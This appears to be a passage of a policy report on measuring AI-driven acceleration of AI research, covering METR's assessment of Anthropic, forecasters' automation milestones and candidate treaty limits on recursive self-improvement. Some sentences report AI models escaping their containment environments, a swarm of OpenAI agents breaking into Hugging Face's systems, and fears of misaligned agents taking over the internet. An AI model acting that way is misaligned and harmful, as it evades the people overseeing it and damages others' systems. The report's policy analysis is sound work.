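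The public can check little of this. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, which removes the most obvious alternative explanation. Better ideas from people, better training data or a lucky model design could also have caused the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

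The 80 percent matters because the July version of the policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as both the fastest earlier pace and the pace expected without AI. If METR's central figures are exactly right, progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, so without AI it would run at 1.2 times the old pace. Progress is then only 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which falls short of the threshold. With the same 80 percent share, progress would have to be 2.67 times as fast as before to pass, which is inside METR's range but well above its central estimate.

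This calculation leaves out any help that coding agents gave during METR's baseline period, so the true ratio may be higher. Readers who accept every number METR published can therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic met its own test.

Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold. As she reads the policy, the first part of the test is how current progress compares with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the second is whether AI plausibly explains the difference. METR's figures come close to satisfying both parts. Another criterion in the policy is whether further acceleration is likely. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year.

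Cotra then worked backwards through the same bottlenecks to estimate how much help researchers must be getting for overall progress to double. If better methods arrive 2 to 3 times as fast, and labour and compute matter equally, the uplift is between 4 and 9. New methods also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and sustaining the faster pace for months takes more help than starting it did. These effects raise her estimate to around 10, which she calls very uncertain.

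Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match for her own figure. The match deserves only modest weight, because her figure starts from METR's doubling and so cannot confirm it, and because self-reported productivity was the evidence METR had found weakest in May.

Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb Kwa used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's range was reasonable on the spring evidence, since the formulas for bottlenecks convert an eightfold rise in code into an overall speed-up of 1.17 to 1.34. To reach the 1.67 that METR's central figures imply for AI's contribution, the formulas need an uplift of about 5.4, roughly twice the best estimate for the second quarter. Either AI's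 help grew very quickly over the summer or the formulas understate what a given amount of help can do. It isn't clear from the public evidence which is true, though the rise in code per engineer suggests the first.

Mowshowitz was not surprised. He notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5, and that people inside the laboratories had been warning of fast progress for some time.

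### Which past to compare with

METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's February wording used 2018 to 2024, and the baselines that replaced it also differ from METR's. The choice of baseline has a large effect because progress had already sped up once.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the public index grew 90 percent faster over two recent years than over the two years before them, with the change in April 2024. METR's time-horizon test, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, shows a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

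By 2025, the whole industry's pace was about 90 percent faster than in the years before April 2024, largely because of a new kind of model. Multiplying this by METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers puts the current pace at about 2.7 times that of 2022 to 2024. This is only a rough guide, because the two versions of the index are not strictly comparable, but it suggests that a threshold with an early baseline could be crossed even if AI did no research.

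METR's window begins almost exactly when the faster period does, which makes a doubling harder to reach and better evidence of something new. But the window is only nineteen months long, which gives little protection against an unusually slow historical rate, one of the reasons METR lists for why its estimate could be too high. A longer window would have mixed two different rates. An inspector would face the same choice of window length, and would have to make it before seeing the scores to avoid suspicion of choosing a window to get a particular answer.

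### November 10: a threshold met by forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked on its assessment. According to Zinner, the company wrote in an amended prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

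The determination relied on a forecast, which avoided the disputes over baselines and causes. A company that expects its next models to double the pace need not prove that its present ones have. An early warning should work this way, since a warning that comes only after the event gives nobody time to prepare. But outsiders lacked the evidence for the forecast. The material that Anthropic had shared with METR and then redacted included forecasts for future models.

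A developer can also shape a forecast more easily than a measurement. Anthropic had reasons to publicly predict fast progress, since investors pay for growth, and to play it down, since governments were discussing limits. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The company declared the threshold met although no outside body could force it to, which makes its statement more believable than a denial would have been. A developer facing penalties for crossing the threshold would have a strong incentive to forecast a figure just under two.

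The announcement and METR's report persuaded many observers, and several forecasters brought forward their forecasts for fully automated research. But these observers were relying on the judgement of the few people who had seen the evidence.

### Evidence the public could not see

METR wrote that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to publish its broad conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Most public discussion has centred on AECI, the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed to be made public, but METR's view of the acceleration rested on more than that index.

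Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a fair concern, especially under a limit on automated research, because publishing a laboratory's most effective methods would give its rivals the progress that the limit is meant to slow. But a company could use the same reasoning to withhold any evidence that it had crossed a threshold. METR did negotiate the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

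METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. This makes the secrecy matter more, because a second team with the same files might have reached 1.5 or 2.5. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let officials who don't depend on that access test the conclusions without publishing the methods.

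### A verdict after the fact

About a month after July 15, Anthropic published its assessment of the models that existed on that date. METR judged on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. At the recent rate of about 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 9 points in those sixteen weeks, more than the 8-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the spring.

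METR published a week after its access ended, despite having a small team and a great deal of material. Most of the delay in reaching a verdict came from the measure itself, since a change of slope becomes clear only after several more models have appeared on the steeper trend. Waiting for them makes the verdict more reliable but less useful. By the time anyone outside Anthropic could say that the July models might have crossed the threshold, the company had trained better ones and begun using them to work on the next models.

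## Using forecasters' milestones as possible limits

A treaty could name a point that AI has not yet reached and forbid anyone to pass it, to try to avoid a verdict after the fact. Forecasters have described several such points. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The group wrote its definitions to predict when AI would reach each point, but an inspector needs other things from a definition.

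### The superhuman coder

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In March 2027 OpenBrain obtains a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, define this as an AI system that meets three numerical conditions:

- The company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
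- On average, each agent finishes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- All the agents together use no more than 5 percent of the company's compute.

A company with 1,000 research engineers would therefore need to be able to run 30,000 agents. Speed is measured by how quickly tasks are finished, so an agent that writes code no faster than its rivals could qualify by making fewer mistakes. Coding tasks include implementing an experiment, but not thinking it up or deciding whether to allocate chips to it. Classified by who sets goals and judges results, a superhuman coder is automated engineering on a huge scale and at a low price.

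*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assigns a progress multiplier to this milestone and to three later ones. The multiplier is the number of weeks it would take, without any post-2024 AI, to match one week of algorithmic progress with the AI at that milestone. It covers only progress from better methods, because it assumes no significant growth in training compute. The last column below converts it into overall progress, assuming that methods supply half of normal progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

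| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier for algorithmic progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of AI research, under the three conditions above | March 2027 | 5 | 3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers | August 2027 | 25 | 13 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | About 126 |
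| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | About 1,000 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold. They reduced this to a multiplier of 5 to allow for the bottlenecks that Amdahl's law describes. They later added a disclaimer that they had relied heavily on intuition for all four multipliers.

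The condition on compute makes the milestone depend on prices as well as ability. *Timelines Forecast* assumed that the cost of running a model would fall about 50-fold a year. The critique *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* expected a fall closer to 10-fold, and calculated that this slower rate would delay the milestone by many months.

### Milestones defined by what a company would give up

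In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new forecasting model and changed the group's main milestone to the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The system does not have to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous. For calculations, the group imagines placing the system in a present-day laboratory and removing every human coder. The system is an Automated Coder if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, and if the system uses no more than 5 percent of the compute.

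A Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent milestone for all of AI research, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the model, the system must be an Automated Coder and also match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's best researcher. It may use 1 percent of the compute for this, because laboratories spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on coding.

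The term "superhuman AI researcher" has two meanings. The 2025 scenario required 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, while the later model requires only equal productivity. A company could meet the later definition well before the earlier one. If a treaty used the term without defining it, governments would argue about which definition applied.

### From coding to taste to a feedback loop

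The model simulates how AI changes the pace of research as it becomes more capable. Automated coding lets a laboratory implement experiments faster, until the supply of chips limits how many it can run. After that, research taste matters more.

In the model, how soon a Superhuman AI Researcher follows an Automated Coder depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is when coding is fully automated, and how quickly that taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one.

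Once AI does all the research, each improvement takes more effort because ideas become harder to find, but each improved AI also has better research taste and gets more from that effort. If the gains from taste outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. In the AI 2027 forecasts, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the newer forecasting model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months under the older assumption and 45 under the newer one.

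The newer model includes growth in compute, which shortens these times. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings became faster through research taste alone. Some runs reached superintelligence within months of full automation, while in others the acceleration died out until more chips arrived. Progress could therefore differ greatly between two laboratories after they pass the same milestone.

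### Setting the point where coding is fully automated

The model's predicted date depends on how capable an Automated Coder must be. The AI Futures Project first worked this out from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. The project used a stricter version in which the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time, and extended the trend to the horizon it thought an Automated Coder would need.

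Nobody knows what that horizon is. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's central guess in April 2025 was tasks that take a person 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed a month and a half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model on the trend, had a horizon of 15 minutes. The forecast also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this assumption alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

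In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other starting points. The one they trust most is coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 to get AI's contribution and assume that this contribution doubles at regular intervals:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

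Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the uplift needed were 32, the full model's median figure, the date would be less than four months later. If present uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the date would be September 2027. The forecast is much less sensitive to the end point than the time-horizon method was, but it depends on a survey figure that probably overstates AI's contribution.

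The other new starting point is revenue. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and extends that trend to the revenue its authors think an Automated Coder would bring. Auditors can check revenue, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to each method himself and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

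### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The first row is for the superhuman coder and the others are for the less demanding Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
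| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about the AI Futures Project's initial forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the group considered 2027 the most likely year but never predicted it with confidence, and that the authors' medians were later.

Most of the change in December 2025 came from rebuilding the model rather than from new evidence. Under Lifland's central assumptions, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The older model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and a programming error had inflated its estimates of these speed-ups. About another year came from accounting for the compute that experiments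 need.

By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group shortened its estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. A treaty limit set at his December figure would have been three times as permissive as one set at his April figure.

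The August changes were smaller, but opinions still ranged widely. Brendan Halstead, the third author, expected an Automated Coder by January 2029. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, reports that all its authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be an Automated Coder, so Lifland's date for full coding automation moved about two years earlier in twelve weeks.

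### The 1.7 figure

The forecasters made the change mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The forecasters combined the two figures and concluded that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7 times, close to the 1.67 that METR's central figures imply. METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.1 if its share stayed at 80 percent.

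The figure measures overall progress, not staff productivity, and is on a different scale from the multipliers in *AI 2027*, which count only algorithmic progress. If methods supply half of progress, an overall multiplier of 1.7 requires methods to improve 2.4 times as fast. That is well short of the multiplier of 5 that the scenario gave a superhuman coder, but Lifland and colleagues calculate that it is still about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

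Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The forecasters therefore kept only the simulated histories that produced that speed-up in that month, and in half of these a Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived by February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The February date is the least reliable because the few simulations that pass such a strict filter are mostly ones with extreme assumptions. Also requiring the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the forecast slower.

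Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises two objections. First, he thinks growth in the compute available for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If he is right, AI's share of the acceleration would be smaller. Second, he argues that evidence about automated AI research shows nothing about the next step, to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because that step may require data that only slow work outside AI can supply. This objection doesn't affect the 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it does affect how much danger would follow from reaching one.

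### Milestones that companies set

AI companies have announced milestones of their own. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

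OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate or maximum cost, and OpenAI relied on its own measurements. OpenAI's people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The intern is either automated engineering or automated experimentation, depending on whether people or the system interpret the experiments.

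The March 2028 target is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and AI safety, but does not say it must match the best human researchers. OpenAI could therefore meet its target without having a Superhuman AI Researcher, or have one and still describe it as supervised.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there was a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. He imagines someone telling a system, "Make a better version of yourself", and the system doing the rest alone. This would be a single cycle of recursive self-improvement.

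### The milestones as legal limits

A legal limit has to describe something that happens, that an outsider can observe, and that comes early enough for stopping to help.

| Milestone | What kind of thing is it? | Who could observe it? | What danger lies beyond it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | An ability, which OpenAI announced in September 2026 | OpenAI, or outsiders who set it new tasks | Nearly all of it: people still direct the research |
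| Superhuman coder | An ability with numerical conditions | Inspectors able to run the agents on the company's own chips | Most of it: five months to a superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027* |
| Automated Coder | A hypothetical preference | Nobody directly | Most of it, but perhaps with little warning |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A hypothetical preference | Nobody directly | Much of it, but the company no longer needs human researchers to continue |
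| AI trains its successor unaided | An event | Anyone with complete logs of the training run | Further cycles, which could start at once |

The Automated Coder is useful to forecasters because it condenses thousands of tasks into one comparison between all of a company's engineers and all its AI. Inspectors can't use this comparison because no company will ever have to choose between the two. When a company's preference changes, nobody does anything differently and nothing shows up in the logs. Inspectors couldn't rely on asking executives either, because an executive whose company faced penalties for preferring the AI would say it preferred the engineers.

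Inspectors could try to test the preference by taking AI away from one group of engineers for a month and taking the engineers away from a similar project. The trial would probably favour AI, because engineers who have stopped writing code by hand would be out of practice, and the agents could spend the month carrying out plans that people had already made. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be even harder to test, because the trial would have to measure who chose better research, and TasteVal, the closest existing test, does not cover the choice of problems.

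The superhuman coder milestone looks more suitable for a treaty because it uses numbers, but it sets the number of agents in proportion to the number of engineers. Suppose 5 percent of a company's chips can run 20,000 sufficiently fast agents. With 1,000 research engineers, the company has 20 agents for each and is within the limit. If it dismisses 400 of them, it has 33 agents for each and is in breach, even though its model and chips haven't changed. If it then rehires 100, the ratio falls below 29 and the company is within the limit again. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the number of agents, but someone would still have to time the company's best engineer, who would have a strong incentive to work fast.

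Clark's milestone is the only one in the table that is an event. A training run has a start time, a recipe and an account that launched it, so complete logs would show whether a person took part. The word "unaided" causes difficulty, because a run would no longer count if one engineer approved one setting, however little the engineer understood. The rule also needs a minimum size for a "successor", or it would treat an agent that improves a tiny model on one chip the same as one that builds a company's next flagship model.

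OpenAI's intern milestone is easier to test. An outside body could give the system unpublished tasks that had taken skilled researchers a few days and record how often it succeeded. But OpenAI announced the intern as an achievement. If the milestone had been a legal limit, the company would have had a reason to set harder tasks or require a higher success rate before admitting that the system qualified, and the milestone's loose definition would have allowed this.

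The milestones also leave different amounts of time to respond. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would within three years. A limit at the Automated Coder milestone would probably come early enough, but not by a safe margin. If the first system to automate coding also had excellent research taste, the margin would disappear.

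A limit at the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would come very late. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably pursue its developers' intended goals, and that China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A cap on training runs could no longer stop a laboratory that already had such a system. If Tadepalli is right that progress outside AI research remains slow, the worst dangers would take longer to arrive, but a treaty could not rely on that.

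These milestones are more useful for setting the size of a compute cap. The AI Futures Model estimates the effective compute at which an Automated Coder would arrive, which is the kind of figure a cap has to stay below. But in August, Kokotajlo and Lifland, working with the same model, expected arrival dates 26 months apart. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, that gap is a more than hundredfold difference in effective compute.

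## Comparing the levels a treaty could name

The failures of the forecasters' milestones suggest what a usable limit needs, but most people who call for a limit have not said where it should fall. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter does not define the mechanisms for doing so.

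### Six tests

Two rival governments could sign and enforce a limit if it passed six tests:

1. Both governments read it the same way.
2. It names something that inspectors can see.
3. It comes before the danger, with time left to act.
4. AI has not already passed it.
5. Companies cannot easily evade it.
6. It spares harmless work.

If a treaty used a vague term, such as a ban on "dangerous" automation, each side would decide for itself what the term meant. In a post before talks planned for September 2026, Chinese state television asked the United States to distinguish a genuine security threat from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that China has many different definitions of "loss of control".

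Anthropic treats detectability as a lower standard than verifiability, because noticing that a rival has cheated is easier than proving that it hasn't. It also says a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

How early a limit must come depends on when the danger arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. If he is right, a limit that AI would not reach until 2028 would come too late.

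The tests also conflict. An earlier limit is more likely to be one that AI has already passed, and it forbids more work that is harmless.

### Banning any coding assistance

A ban on all AI help with coding in AI research would be the easiest limit to state. Inspectors would not have to measure how much of the work AI had done, because a single AI-written function would be a breach. The limit would also apply well before automation became dangerous.

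A ban on all AI help with AI research would put every leading laboratory in breach on the first day. In the spring of 2026 an Anthropic employee said they had not written any code themselves for about five months. The ban would also forbid AI help with safety tests and bug fixes, and an engineer could evade it by asking a chatbot on a private phone and typing in the answer.

A supporter could reply that the ban need only cover the newest models, for a limited time. Anthropic has adopted such a rule. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Read literally, this rules out even coding assistance from that model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for US legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's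 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days in the law.

Both governments could count the days the same way, and access records would show who had used the model. But a company decides when training has finished, and the wording does not cover a partly trained version that researchers use before then.

The delay would also be short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of recursive self-improvement from the capability level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and the true delay would be smaller because the previous model could continue the research during each wait. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. For comparison, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei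 seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also postponed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

### Banning fully automated engineering

A treaty could allow AI to assist with coding but forbid it to turn an engineering goal into working software on its own. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the legal think tank LawAI, comes close to this. It proposes that the United States give China equal access to the world's chips if China agrees to ban recursive self-improvement, which LawAI describes as the use of AI to automate AI development. That description covers automated engineering, but LawAI also considers a partial ban that would limit only the use of AI to improve algorithms.

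The best argument for setting the limit at this level is that every later degree of automation depends on this one. An AI system cannot run its own experiments unless it can build the software for them. Engineers who still do part of the work also keep the knowledge they need to notice when something is wrong.

The main objection is that agents already do this work. Claude succeeded on about three quarters of the most open-ended engineering tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in May 2026. A company could also easily evade a ban on "fully" automated work by assigning one engineer to each project and having them change a line. Without the word "fully", the ban would cover useful repairs, such as finding the setting that crashed thousands of training jobs.

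A defender of the ban could propose limiting it to code that trains frontier models. This would allow more of the harmless work, but the same tools and agents are used on frontier and other projects, so inspectors would have to decide which project each code change belonged to.

LawAI's proposal also shows that a level's effect on the balance between rivals matters as much as its wording. The United States restricts China's access to chips, so better algorithms are China's best chance of catching up. A ban on automated research would remove that chance and leave the American lead in chips, and LawAI argues that China would refuse it unless it got access to chips in return. A compute cap takes more from whichever country has more chips, currently the United States.

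### Requiring approval for each use of compute

Under this limit, AI could write code, design experiments and interpret the results, but a person would have to approve each use of compute. The treaty would forbid a loop in which AI runs an experiment, reads the result and starts the next one without a person's approval.

This limit leaves better evidence than the others. A computing cluster has to track which account started a job, when, and on how many chips, and a company can record the approval beside it. LawAI's advice to laboratory staff on a Californian reporting law lists details that would help the state's officials and that companies could gather. They include the permissions an internal AI system has, the points at which a person must approve its actions, and the share of compute that goes to research AI assists or directs.

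As far as the public record shows, AI has passed this limit only in small projects such as Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments, and people still make the decisions about the largest runs. A rule that applied only above a minimum size would exempt the small projects and still set a limit that current practice has not reached.

The main objection is that approval can become a formality. Suppose agents at a laboratory propose 2,000 experiments a day and 20 researchers approve them. Each researcher then has 100 requests a day and, working eight hours without breaks, 4.8 minutes for each. That is too little time to understand an unfamiliar experiment, let alone find a hidden flaw in it. If only the 40 largest experiments needed approval, each researcher would receive two a day and could spend four hours on each. Requiring approval only above a minimum size therefore makes it more meaningful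 and exempts harmless work, as long as a company cannot split a large experiment into small ones.

### The wording of the Beijing statement

In March 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, met in Beijing and called for a similar red line. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues paraphrase it as a rule that no AI system should be able to improve itself, or any other AI system, without "explicit human approval and assistance". They add that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

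Several parts of the phrase would cause problems in a treaty. "Able to" concerns what a system can do, so a rule against starting experiments without permission would not be enough. The company would need technical locks that an agent could not get around even if it tried. That is a demanding standard. LawAI recounts that in 2026, AI models inside several companies escaped the closed environments meant to contain them, and a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

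The scope of the red line is also uncertain. Clymer and colleagues paraphrase it twice, and the second paraphrase mentions only a system that improves itself. The first also covers an agent that tunes a different, smaller model. Neither sets a minimum size, so either could apply to a student's experiment with a tiny model on a laptop.

"Approval" doesn't specify how much research one decision can cover. A director could approve a whole year's research in one sentence, and every experiment that year would then have explicit human approval. Pressing a button to launch an experiment would count as "assistance", even though that term seems stricter because it requires people to take part in the work.

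A treaty could fill these gaps by saying what the approver must know. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and that they not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without compelling reasons to trust it. By that standard, the approver of an experiment should be able to explain what it tests, what data and method it uses and what result would change the plan, without asking the AI that proposed it. Not every researcher could do so now. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been up to. An approver in that position has no sound basis for refusing a request.

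Human approval has a political advantage over the other limits because people in both China and the West already support it. Clymer's co-authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab as well as at Western institutions. President Xi Jinping, opening a new Chinese-led AI organisation in 2026, called for AI to remain always under human control. Negotiators would still have to agree on the details, where the Beijing wording is weakest.

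### Reserving research direction for people

A treaty could allow automated experimentation and forbid only letting AI choose the research questions and divide the compute among them. The closest existing threshold is OpenAI's Critical level, at which AI has fully automated AI research and development, though a company could reach the treaty's limit somewhat earlier.

Companies would find it easy to accept a limit that reserves direction-setting for humans. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, so the limit would leave most of the work open to automation, and no laboratory is known to have turned direction-setting over to AI. The limit would also keep humans in charge of the decision that matters most to the public, since whoever chooses the research questions decides which abilities a company builds.

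A limit that let AI do 95 percent of the work would do little to slow anyone down. If AI did its share instantly, then by Amdahl's law the laboratory's staff could work up to 20 times as fast as before, until they ran short of chips. Most of the danger from rapid progress could arise while the company complied with the treaty.

The limit would also be hard to check. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas with AI than they can pursue. If an agent ranks a hundred of these ideas and a manager always funds the top ten, the agent has chosen the direction even though a person formally set it.

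A defender of the limit can answer that budgets leave records even when influence doesn't, and that a treaty could require a named person to approve each project's compute and give reasons. That is a good answer, but it turns the limit into another form of compute approval.

### Limiting the speed of progress

Regardless of who does the work, a treaty could also limit the speed of progress, for example to 2 or 5 times the pace without AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a doubling of the pace as a threshold in their safety policies.

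A multiplier measures what many governments fear, that AI will gain abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. A company could not comply with a limit on the multiplier just by keeping a nominal engineer on each project. The limit would also allow a laboratory to automate everything if, for lack of chips, it advanced no faster than before.

METR's work at Anthropic showed the problems with defining a limit as a multiple of the earlier pace of progress. Baselines are open to dispute, and on one reading AI has already passed a limit of 2. It has not yet reached a limit of 5, but a late judgment matters more when progress is faster. At 5 times the old pace, the sixteen weeks that passed before METR judged the July models would bring as much progress as 80 weeks used to.

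*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a broader argument against limits of this kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, but some campaigners who want to ban it define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The article objects that such a ban can only take effect after the harm, when nobody is left to enforce it. Laws that prevent harm forbid the steps leading to it. Nuclear treaties, for example, restrict quantities of fissile material, tests and missile ranges, not "weapons that might end humanity".

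*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) points out that vague definitions are common in law and asks a lawyer whether they are really a problem for a ban. The lawyer replies that ordinary courts can tolerate mistakes, and that the threat of prison deters people from approaching the line. But a ban on AGI would more probably resemble the European Union's AI Act, which imposes fines. Companies would treat it like tax law and arrange their affairs to barely comply with its wording, perhaps avoiding 80 percent of its intended effect. The lawyer also notes that the AI Act's prohibitions apply to selling or using a system, not to developing it. A similar law would poorly suit automated research, which companies do internally.

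A defender of the multiplier can accept much of this and still disagree with the conclusion. Faster research is an earlier step that makes a catastrophe more likely, so a limit of 2 or 5 does act in advance. Missile range, one of the lawyer's own examples, is also a measure of performance. Whether a limit measures performance matters less than whether inspectors can check it before the harm happens.

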